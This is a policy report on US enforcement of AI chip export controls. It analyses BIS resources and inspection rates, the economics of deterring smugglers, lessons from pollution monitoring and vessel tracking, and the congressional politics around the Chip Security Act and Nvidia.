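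## Whether the penalties deter

The company in Johor lost its licence because BIS checked ten servers that were not reporting within a few days, and inspectors arrived a week later. If BIS had been too busy to check, the company would probably have kept its licence and its deposit. Smugglers have reason to fear a penalty only if BIS is likely to carry out the checks needed to impose it.

### What BIS can afford

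Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts the agency's budget for fiscal 2026 at $235 million. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, with most of the increase going to enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, explained to a House committee in July what the money would buy (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*):

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
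|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 25 | 65 |

Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had only 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025. BIS has since roughly doubled its presence abroad, but Kessler still described enforcement resources as "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than staff could handle. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, the FY 2027 request includes 38 engineers who could also testify as technical witnesses. BIS would need such witnesses to explain ping timings to a jury.

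Congress seems willing to pay. A House bill would provide the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*, and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the Senate figure at $414.2 million. But neither bill is law, and the government is running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. Stopgaps generally hold agencies near their previous funding level, so BIS may have to wait until spring for most of its hiring.

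More money for BIS will not necessarily produce more chip investigations. The agency's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found that it had no long-term plan for its staffing needs.

### How often BIS checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them. If 12 officers shared that work, each did roughly 135 checks, or more than one every two working days. These checks cover everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals, so only some of them involve AI chips.

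The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks on 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about one check per 14,600 exports. A shipment of restricted chips should be much more likely to be checked, because BIS picks risky shipments and most exports are harmless. The audit did not cover Malaysia or Singapore, where many smuggled chips go first.

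More worryingly, the auditors found that BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks it had approved open in its case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on an internal watch list. BIS managers learned about all this from the auditors, partly because the case system can't send reminders. If a telemetry system produced thousands of alarms, they would go through the same process, so BIS would need better case tracking before it could use many of them.

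### From offence to judgment

Recent chip cases have taken one to three years. In the quickest, Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company exported or tried to export chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and both pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 (Justice Department, *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). The court set sentencing for February 2026, about 16 months after the scheme began (FOX 4, *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*).

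The Florida case has been slower. Fortune (2025) reports that the group allegedly shipped 400 Nvidia A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, before law enforcement disrupted two more shipments. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reports that a Tampa man who used a fake real estate office has pleaded guilty in what appears to be the same case. His plea came nearly two years after the last completed shipment. In the Super Micro case, Sun's sentencing is due more than two years after the sales.

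Larger cases may be coming. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California company, whom prosecutors accuse of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). A buyer in China can get most of the useful life out of a smuggled chip in the two or three years before anyone is sentenced.

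### Who pays the fines

BIS has become much tougher, measured by total penalties. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Kessler testified that by July 2026 administrative penalties were double the 2025 total. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026).

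This is a reasonable budget argument but weak evidence of deterrence, because the money comes mostly from large companies with assets in the United States. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for fiscal 2025. It had the money to pay and a strong reason to settle, while a shell company in Malaysia has neither.

BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and a combined 2,668 months of imprisonment in fiscal 2025, but these totals cover more than chip cases. The list includes people who sent drones to drug traffickers in Mexico and filed false papers for stolen cars.

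The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* quotes David Peters, the enforcement chief, as calling ECRA's financial penalties "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He may be right that the maximum fines are too low to deter big companies that treat them as a business cost, but raising the maximum would make little difference to a smuggler who never pays.

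### When smuggling pays

The economist Gary Becker proposed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a person weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. This gives a rough test of whether the penalties are large enough to deter users from falsifying chip telemetry.

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for *V* and resells it in China at a 50% markup, which earns 0.5*V*. If caught, the smuggler earns nothing and pays a fine of 2*V*. With a probability *p* of being caught, the expected profit is:

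0.5*V*(1 − *p*) − 2*Vp*

This reaches zero when *p* is 20%. If the authorities cannot collect the fine and the smuggler loses only the server, the loss is *V* and the threshold rises to 33%. More generally, for a markup *m* and a loss of *L* times the server's value, smuggling is profitable if the chance of being caught is below *m* ÷ (*m* + *L*).

The 50% markup is an assumption, though the Financial Times reported something close to it in July 2025. Chinese sellers were then asking up to about $490,000 for a rack of eight Nvidia B200 chips, roughly half as much again as the American price. Asking prices change quickly, and the smuggler has to share the markup with brokers and shippers. Court papers usually give only the purchase price. In Hsu's case, The Wire China reports an order of 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 a chip. The thresholds are quite sensitive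 to the markup:

| Markup | Only the server is lost | Only a fine of 2*V* is paid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Epoch AI's median guess was that 25% of smuggling is detected. At that rate and a 50% markup, a smuggler would lose an average of $37,500 on a $300,000 server if the fine were always collected, but make $37,500 if they lost only the server. So whether smuggling is profitable could depend entirely on whether the fine is collected. But Epoch AI's estimate counts allegations by journalists as detection, and many of these will never lead to a fine or a seizure. If only half of detected cases ended in a penalty, the chance of a penalty would be 12.5%, and smuggling would be profitable with or without the fine.

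Deterrence also depends on when a smuggler is caught. A smuggler caught after delivery has already been paid, and if nobody can confiscate the profit or collect a fine, smuggling is profitable however likely detection is. Telemetry may detect smuggling too late, because a chip cannot send reports while it is in a crate. The missing reports might alert investigators during shipment, but by the time inspectors confirm that a server is gone, its buyer may already be running it in Shenzhen.

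Delay also makes fines a weaker deterrent. To a smuggler who discounts the future by 20% a year, a fine of 2*V* due in two years is equivalent to about 1.4*V* today, which raises the threshold from 20% to about 26%.

The calculation leaves out prison, which is probably what most worries a broker in Texas or a Super Micro executive. Prison matters much less to an organiser in Shenzhen who does not plan to travel. Longer sentences may add little deterrence even for people the US can arrest. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment, although most of the research he reviewed concerned ordinary crime, not smuggling by businesses.

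A smuggler's risk of being caught also grows with each shipment. If each shipment has a 10% chance of being caught, a group that makes ten has only a 35% chance of avoiding detection on all of them. Getting caught once can expose the earlier shipments and end the business. BIS therefore has a good reason to go after big repeat smugglers, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that disrupting large rings is broadly the aim.

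### What falsification changes

False telemetry is valuable to a smuggler because it lowers *p*, the chance of being caught. Suppose honest reporting would give BIS a 30% chance of catching a diverted server. With a 50% markup and a collectable fine of 2*V*, the smuggler would lose 0.25*V* on average and should give up. If false reports cut the chance to 10%, the smuggler would instead gain 0.25*V* on average, and so would be willing to pay up to that amount for the deception, or $75,000 on a $300,000 server.

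BIS could add a penalty for falsification, but it would have to be at least 2.5*V*, more than the original fine, to make smuggling unprofitable again at a 10% chance of detection. For one $300,000 server, BIS would have to charge about two false reports at the fixed maximum of $374,474 each. For 500 servers, it would have to charge about 1,000, which it could reach only by counting each server's reports separately. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% would be an easier way to remove the profit.

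A separate penalty for falsification is still worth having because it could apply even when BIS cannot prove diversion. If BIS could prove only the falsification in another 15% of cases, a collectable fine of about 1.7*V* in those cases would remove the profit.

A separate penalty might also deter people who do not share in the profit from smuggling a server. A technician offered $5,000 to leave an old site label in place might refuse if there were even a small chance of a criminal record, and the smuggler would then have to find someone else.

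Someone who has already moved servers to China faces severe penalties for the move. Without a separate penalty for falsifying telemetry, lying adds little to that risk and makes detection less likely. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticised an early draft of the Chip Security Act for not specifying what would happen to users who spoofed their telemetry. Any such penalty should apply only to deliberate deception, because operators who risked a heavy fine for every mislabelled rack would avoid voluntary reporting schemes.

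### Evidence from pollution audits

Nobody has measured how chip smugglers respond to penalties. Pollution regulators have faced a problem similar to falsified chip telemetry for decades, because the factories they monitor often supply the data or pay whoever collects it.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial, run with the state regulator, that covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

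Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to pass a plant that was actually over the limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

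This trial is the best evidence that honest reports can change behaviour without higher penalties. It introduced several reforms together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. It also involved factories that could not quickly disappear. An established data centre would probably respond in a similar way because it has buildings, tenants and a need for new chips, but a shell company that exists for a single shipment would not.

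*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a later trial in Gujarat that tested whether more inspections would help. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and picked the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The paper estimates that a visit the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

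This suggests that 40 more BIS officers abroad will achieve much more if they know where to go. Even telemetry too rough to prove a case could help. Tang and Tran report that members of their expert working group valued location checks mainly for narrowing attention to chips that go silent or turn up in unexpected countries. BIS should still choose some visits at random, because otherwise a smuggler who learned to produce reassuring telemetry could expect to avoid them.

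### What automatic monitors changed

From 2012, China replaced air-quality readings handled by local officials with monitors that sent data automatically. The officials had a reason to underreport pollution, because their superiors judged them partly on air quality. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, made 654 comparisons of readings just before and after the switch, across many cities. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, jumped by 35% and stayed higher. The air did not suddenly get dirtier on the day each city switched, so the earlier figures must have been too low.

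Signed telemetry could bring a similar improvement over inventory reports that an operator types in. But cheats can also tamper with automated monitors. In 2018, a Chinese court convicted 16 people of interfering with six monitoring stations in Linfen about 100 times in a year. A former head of the local environment bureau received two years in prison.

Automatic monitors on the polluter's own property are even easier to manipulate. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared data from such monitors with satellite readings. The two sources broadly agreed where the new limits were looser, but the satellite readings did not confirm the reported cuts where the limits were strictest. Exported chips also sit on the user's property, so BIS should expect the most falsification where the controls matter most. It would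 learn little about this from a trial with cooperative cloud companies.

Regulators can also penalise missing data. American power plants in the federal acid rain programme must surrender a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. If a plant's monitor usually works, the plant can fill a short gap with the average of the readings on either side. As the monitor becomes less reliable, the plant must assume higher emissions. Once the monitor's availability falls below 80%, the plant must assume that it emitted the maximum possible during the gap, so the operator saves nothing by switching the monitor off.

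BIS could copy this by counting chips with long unexplained gaps in their telemetry as missing when it decides how many more a company may buy. It would need an exception for idle chips, because big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, according to CSIS. Owners could declare which chips are idle and switch on a random sample when asked.

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025), by Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, describes a more recent experiment with financial penalties at 317 plants in the Gujarati city of Surat, all with automatic monitors. Some plants had to buy permits for their emissions and put down a deposit from which the regulator could deduct penalties. The rest stayed under the existing system, in which violations could lead to closure but often went unpunished. Plants in the market cut particulate emissions by 20% to 30% relative to the others.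 They held enough permits 99% of the time, while plants under the existing system met their standards only 66% of the time.

Both groups had monitors, so the difference came from the rules attached to the data. The market and the deposit were introduced together, so the difference can't be credited to the deposit alone. Still, the result supports collecting money before delivery instead of threatening a larger fine that may never be paid.

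### Ships that switch off their signals

Ships are a closer analogy for chip diversion because they move. Large vessels broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions, and crews can switch it off. In *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) looked for long gaps in the signals of fishing vessels far from shore, in places where satellites normally received them well. They found more than 55,000 apparently deliberate gaps between 2017 and 2019, which hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity.

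The gaps clustered near the edges of national waters and in places where ships transfer catches to one another, both useful to illegal fishers. Some crews had other motives, such as hiding from pirates or from rivals who might follow them to a good fishing ground. BIS could similarly learn what normal reporting looks like at each site, then look for unusual gaps near risky resellers or shipping routes.

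This would still miss chips that never reported. *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared AIS signals with satellite images and found that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Many had no legal duty to broadcast. Researchers could count them only because radar satellites detect ships whether or not they transmit. Satellites cannot detect which chips are inside a building, so BIS would have to rely on sales records and a register.

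A false signal can also become part of a successful prosecution. In 2022, a campaign group alleged that the tanker Suez Rajan was carrying Iranian oil in breach of American sanctions. US prosecutors later alleged that the people involved had used false AIS reports, forged documents and transfers between ships to hide the oil's origin. The company that owned the tanker pleaded guilty in April 2023 and paid almost $2.5 million, and the United States seized more than 980,000 barrels of oil.

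The seizure probably hurt more than the fine. It was possible because the tanker's operator agreed to bring the cargo to Texas. An operator with an international business to protect may do that, but a smuggler whose servers are already in China has little reason to send them back.

### Accredited export auditors

BIS might be able to get more checks done without hiring hundreds of inspectors. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal by Aarne and Grunewald that Avellar and Grunewald cite, would have BIS accredit private auditors to check exporters and their customers. Auditors could inspect data centres, trace shipping papers or review whether a seller had properly investigated its buyers. Avellar and Grunewald rate reviews of a seller's investigations as moderately effective and not invasive. Exporters could arrange audits voluntarily, or BIS could require them as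 a condition of export.

The Gujarat trial suggests that exporters should not choose and pay their own auditors. If Super Micro did, a lenient auditor would win more business than a strict one. BIS should instead assign auditors at random and have exporters pay into an independently managed fund, which would pay auditors the same fee whatever they found. Random assignment would also make it harder for a customer to cultivate a friendly auditor, as Company-1 allegedly did.

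BIS would need to repeat some of the audits itself. If private auditors visited 500 data centres a year and BIS revisited one in five, it would make 100 visits, equivalent to about 5% of the end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025. It would have to revisit quickly, before a company could plausibly claim to have sold or moved the servers since the audit. Auditors who repeatedly missed empty racks or dummy servers would lose their accreditation, and any who knowingly signed false reports could face the same misrepresentation charges as an operator.

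Private auditors have limits that higher pay will not fix. They cannot enter a warehouse without permission, and they may be reluctant to accuse a company with powerful local connections. A country that distrusts American inspectors might not welcome private ones working for BIS either. Small resellers would struggle more than Dell or Nvidia to afford the fees, so the fund could charge by the value of chips sold.

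Accreditation would also require BIS to examine applicants, investigate complaints and follow up on bad audits. BIS lost track of 99 of its own checks, so it is not yet ready to supervise thousands carried out by others. It could start with a few dozen data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, paying randomly assigned auditors from a common fund and powering on a sample of servers after each visit. BIS could then compare the auditors' counts with its own to see how many missing servers they had failed to report.

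## How enforcement gaps affect political support for the controls

BIS can hire inspectors and accredit auditors only while Congress and the president want the controls enforced. Smuggling could erode that support, because opponents can cite smuggled chips as proof that the controls don't work, and the measures that would stop smuggling may annoy the companies and countries subject to them. But smuggling could also make politicians angry enough to tighten the rules.

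### Smuggling as an argument against the controls

Some people argue that smuggling discredits the controls. Hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China anyway, they say, so the controls deny it little. Meanwhile, honest sellers pay for licences and lose customers, while smugglers profit from the markup. They conclude that the United States would do better to sell the chips openly and collect the revenue.

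Parts of this argument have appeared in public. Hoefer called location tracking a "mirage" that would burden responsible companies while smugglers carried on. In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, and TechNet, another trade group, warned that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals" (Transformer). But Hoefer and the trade groups were objecting to tracking, not arguing for lifting the controls.

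The argument is also weaker than it seems. Smugglers could not charge a large markup in China if the chips were easy to get, so the controls must be restricting supply.

Jensen Huang was the most influential critic of the controls, but he did not cite smuggling as evidence against them, which would have been hard to do while denying that there was any evidence of diversion. He made that denial on a trip to Taiwan in May 2025, where he also called export control "a failure" because it had cost Nvidia its market share and encouraged Chinese companies to make their own chips. Later that month he told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position", a remark that Senator Ruben Gallego read back to him in December 2026. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales* describes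 him as consistently arguing that the restrictions hurt American competitiveness without slowing Chinese AI.

The government's explanations for relaxing the controls did not rely on smuggling either:

| Decision | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|
| May 2025: BIS says it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | The burden on companies, and offence to countries the rule treated as second-tier |
| July 2025: the administration agrees to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China | A trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
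| December 2025: President Trump announces H200 sales to China | American jobs, and a 25% payment to the US government |

If anything, officials played down smuggling. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, said in June 2025 that AI servers were far too large to smuggle in a briefcase and easy to count. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials and influenced their decision to license sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). If the senators' suspicion was right, officials relaxed the controls partly because they thought the controls were working. No public finding has confirmed or rejected that suspicion.

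Trump announced the H200 decision on the same day that the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case that involved H200s (*Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*). The timing does not show that the administration had given up on stopping the trade and decided to tax it, because Hsu had pleaded guilty in that case two months earlier and Trump did not mention smuggling as a reason. Warren worried that Trump might silence the Justice Department to protect the sales.

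Lobbying is a better explanation for the decisions. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, led the campaign and spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer in 2025 that the White House had begun "prioritising US chip firms' market share". Neither account proves that Nvidia caused the decisions, but both fit the reasons officials gave much better than smuggling does.

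### Whether tracking is feasible

Attempts to close the enforcement gaps have met more determined opposition than the gaps themselves. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

SIA had reason to be cautious. Nobody has tested location checks at scale, and the act would apply to other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. In 2025 the trade groups asked for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated, a normal request when a law will set a deadline. The original bill allowed only 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years.

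Supporters reply that no redesign is needed, because recent Nvidia chips already contain the keys. One IAPS estimate is that the work could take as little as six months, and the later versions of the bill allow a year. The bill also allows inspections or certified inventories instead of pings. The upper estimate for running a worldwide set of landmark servers for a year is close to the $10 million that CBS News reports for the lobbying campaign.

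The most damaging reply came from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill. In a 12 November interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do what the bill required. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

Foster wants the bill to pass, Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm what he said. Still, his account fits what Nvidia was doing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had been demonstrating location verification privately for months. That was before SIA called the requirements potentially infeasible. Eighteen days after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence.

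Foster and SIA could both be right about different things. Nvidia's engineers may have meant that they could build the feature, which doesn't show how well it would work against a determined smuggler. It is still fair to call tracking at global scale "untested", but "infeasible" is now hard to defend for Nvidia's recent chips, and Nvidia let its trade association keep using that word in public.

### Security and privacy

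Security critics worry that a tracking system would give attackers a new target in every chip and data centre, and that a flaw in a required feature would exist in all of them at once. R Street Institute, for example, has warned about attacks on the landmark servers. A central register would also show a thief or a foreign military where large numbers of valuable chips are. Nvidia's David Reber made a related case against kill switches.

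A ping-based check adds less risk than these critics fear. As Transformer points out, it needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and it does not expose the data the chip is processing. An attack on the landmarks would not switch off any chips. The register is a more serious risk, because confidentiality rules would not protect it from hackers. BIS could reduce that risk by storing a region instead of an address for chips that had passed their checks.

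Critics have better evidence for their concern that once Congress can locate chips, it may also seek to control them. Foster's first proposal, which he described to Reuters in 2025, combined tracking with a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act left out the startup block, but Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

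How much privacy customers lose depends heavily on which system Congress and Commerce choose. A ping reveals a rough location, while Fleet Intelligence sends much more detailed records to a server run by an American company. A foreign cloud provider might accept the ping and reasonably object to Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia is imposing the more revealing system, so its trade association has a weak argument when it cites customers' privacy against the act.

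### China's complaint about backdoors

China's internet regulator turned these worries into a diplomatic dispute when it summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let the company sell H20s in China again. According to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), the regulator summoned Nvidia to discuss American plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20. A few days later, a senior US official confirmed that Washington was discussing "the types of software or physical changes you could make" to chips.

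Beijing had reason to be suspicious of American chips. The White House had just recommended exploring location features, and members of Congress had introduced a bill in May to require them. The United States had excluded Huawei's network equipment because of what the Chinese government might make the company do, without first publishing proof of a backdoor. A Chinese agency applying the same standard would be cautious about American chips.

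The specific accusation is much weaker. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and China has not published evidence that the H20 had one. The regulator attributed its claim to unnamed American AI experts. Readers of Schneier's blog doubted the claim, and one asked how a GPU that does not handle its own network connection could receive a remote shutdown command. Nvidia could not prove its denial either, because nobody outside the company can fully check a proprietary chip.

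China also had an economic reason to make the complaint. It wants its data centres to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and in November 2025 it reportedly ordered new state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. No American law required tracking at that point. Nvidia might have lost those sales even if nobody in Washington had mentioned tracking, although the idea gave Beijing a convenient argument.

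### What buyer countries want

Other governments have less reason than China to fear an American backdoor, but they still have to decide who polices the data centres on their territory. Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times in March 2025 that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment containing Nvidia chips. Singapore has said it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it does not tolerate companies that use Singapore to evade them. In both countries, a signal sent directly from a data centre to an American server would bypass the local authorities.

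These concerns can change policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to most countries, partly to prevent diversion through them. Nvidia opposed it, many governments resented how it ranked them, and BIS cited the diplomatic damage as one reason for rescinding it. This is the clearest case of opposition defeating a measure against diversion, though the administration that took office in January 2025 might have scrapped its predecessor's rule anyway.

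Location checks would intrude less than a national cap and could help a buyer country by making a blanket restriction unnecessary. Malaysia and Singapore now face the licence requirement in the November 2026 rule, which treats honest and dishonest buyers alike until an exporter proves otherwise. A Malaysian data centre that could show where its chips were might prefer tracking to waiting months for a licence. BIS would have to offer faster approval to buyers who accept tracking, which it has not promised to do.

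Critics of the bill argue that tracking would push buyers who dislike the terms towards Huawei. In 2025 Transformer judged that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. Some buyers already avoid relying on one country's technology. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) carries a headline about Malaysia building two separate sovereign AI systems with American and Chinese technology, though that may have nothing to do with tracking. Nobody has published a count of sales lost because of location checks, and the best test so far will be whether neoclouds leave Nvidia over its new requirement.

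Malaysia and Singapore could also run part of the system. If a Malaysian agency ran a landmark server in Johor and shared only failed checks with BIS, that would answer much of the sovereignty objection. But BIS would then depend on that agency to report failed checks involving a large local investor.

### Who gains from a tracking law

Some of the bill's supporters have money at stake too. GeoComply sells location checks and co-wrote a 2026 paper arguing that existing location technology could help enforce the controls. A law requiring location checks would create a large new market for companies like it. Accredited auditors would benefit from a law that accepted audits, and would presumably argue for frequent ones.

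Other interests are less obvious. Transformer quoted James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute as saying that Nvidia's chips already held the necessary keys, and disclosed that the institute funds Transformer's publisher. The institute sells nothing, but it campaigns for stronger controls on AI. Martin notes that Nvidia's tool is free, but if BIS came to rely on it, Nvidia would run the system used to judge its own customers.

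None of this makes the technical claims wrong. Anyone can check the physics of a ping, and Petrie's point about the keys relies on Nvidia's own documentation. A vendor's estimate of its product's accuracy deserves more suspicion, especially before an independent trial has tested it.

### Smuggling as an argument for tighter controls

Members of Congress have mostly responded to smuggling by asking for tighter controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, the same month prosecutors charged the three men in the Super Micro case. Few technology bills get a unanimous vote, and the chip industry opposed this one.

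The vote is weaker evidence that the Super Micro case changed minds. Tom Cotton, a Republican, had introduced the Senate version in May 2025, and the House version had sponsors from both parties from the start. In January, the same committee had also voted by a large majority for the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China. Its members wanted tighter controls before they heard of the dummy servers, and the indictment gave them a vivid example to cite.

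Smuggling cases continued to produce political pressure through the summer. Warren invited Huang to testify in June, after prosecutors alleged several diversion schemes, including two worth $160 million and $510 million (Quartz, 2026). Huang declined and offered senators a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead. On 11 June, members of the Senate Banking Committee called for a vote on bipartisan bills to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

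The New York Times reported on Megaspeed's ownership and purchases on 10 November, and Huang resigned and returned within two weeks. By December, Huang could no longer stay away from Congress. House lawmakers questioned him in private for more than 11 hours, two days before the public Senate hearing (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

At the hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked Huang whether he believed anyone was smuggling chips. According to the transcript in the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*, Huang answered that, regretfully, he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He added that the supply chain had "sources of leakages", and that Nvidia could comply fully with the law and still need the government's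 help.

Right after that admission, Scott said he thought export control bills from three Republican senators, McCormick, Banks and Ricketts, belonged in the defence bill, and that he hoped Huang would support them. This exchange is the most direct evidence of a lawmaker using an exposed gap to argue for tighter law. In his opening statement, Scott had asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

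Warren agreed with Scott about the danger but blamed the government as well as Nvidia. She accused Huang of lying about smuggling and said the Commerce Department had reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. Huang denied knowingly selling to smugglers. According to McGuire, Huang testified that he probably learned around 2025 that some chips were possibly being smuggled. In May 2025 he had denied that there was any evidence of smuggling, though he may have learned of it later.

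Huang's public position had moved by the time he wrote *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), in which he said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". Three days earlier, NVIDIA had expressed "confidence in Congress" to set limits on which chips could go to countries of concern and in what quantities, and had backed legislation to support the remote access rules. It did not endorse the Chip Security Act. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report describing NVIDIA's announcement as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls.

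Nvidia announced the voluntary programme the day before Huang appeared before the House. It may have changed its mind, or it may have hoped the programme would make a law seem less necessary. Either way, it would have had little reason to change its position so much if nobody had exposed Megaspeed.

### Comparing two defence bills

Congress considered similar chip measures for two defence bills in a row, and comparing them helps to show what affected the outcome. The bill it passed in December 2025 left out the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Warren blames Huang's lobbying for the defeat, and repeated the charge in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026). A year later, the negotiated text of the second bill contains the Chip Security Act,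 the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

The industry lobbied in both years. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that in September 2026 the two companies were pressing the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Since lobbying was common to both years, something else must explain the different result, and several things had changed:

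| What changed after December 2025 | Why it might have helped the chip measures |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors brought the Super Micro case, and reporters exposed Megaspeed | The gaps looked far larger than Nvidia had admitted |
| The administration allowed H200 sales to China | Members who disagreed wanted to stop it from selling better chips |
| Reporters revealed Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive | Nvidia lost credibility, and the story drew attention to export controls |
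| Voters elected a new Congress in November 2026 | Companies and outgoing members expected tougher scrutiny in 2027 |

The H200 sales are a strong alternative to smuggling as an explanation for part of the package. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and McGuire says it is meant to prevent the government from relaxing those limits later, which makes it a response to a policy choice. Smuggling explains the Chip Security Act much better, because that bill's whole purpose is to detect diversion.

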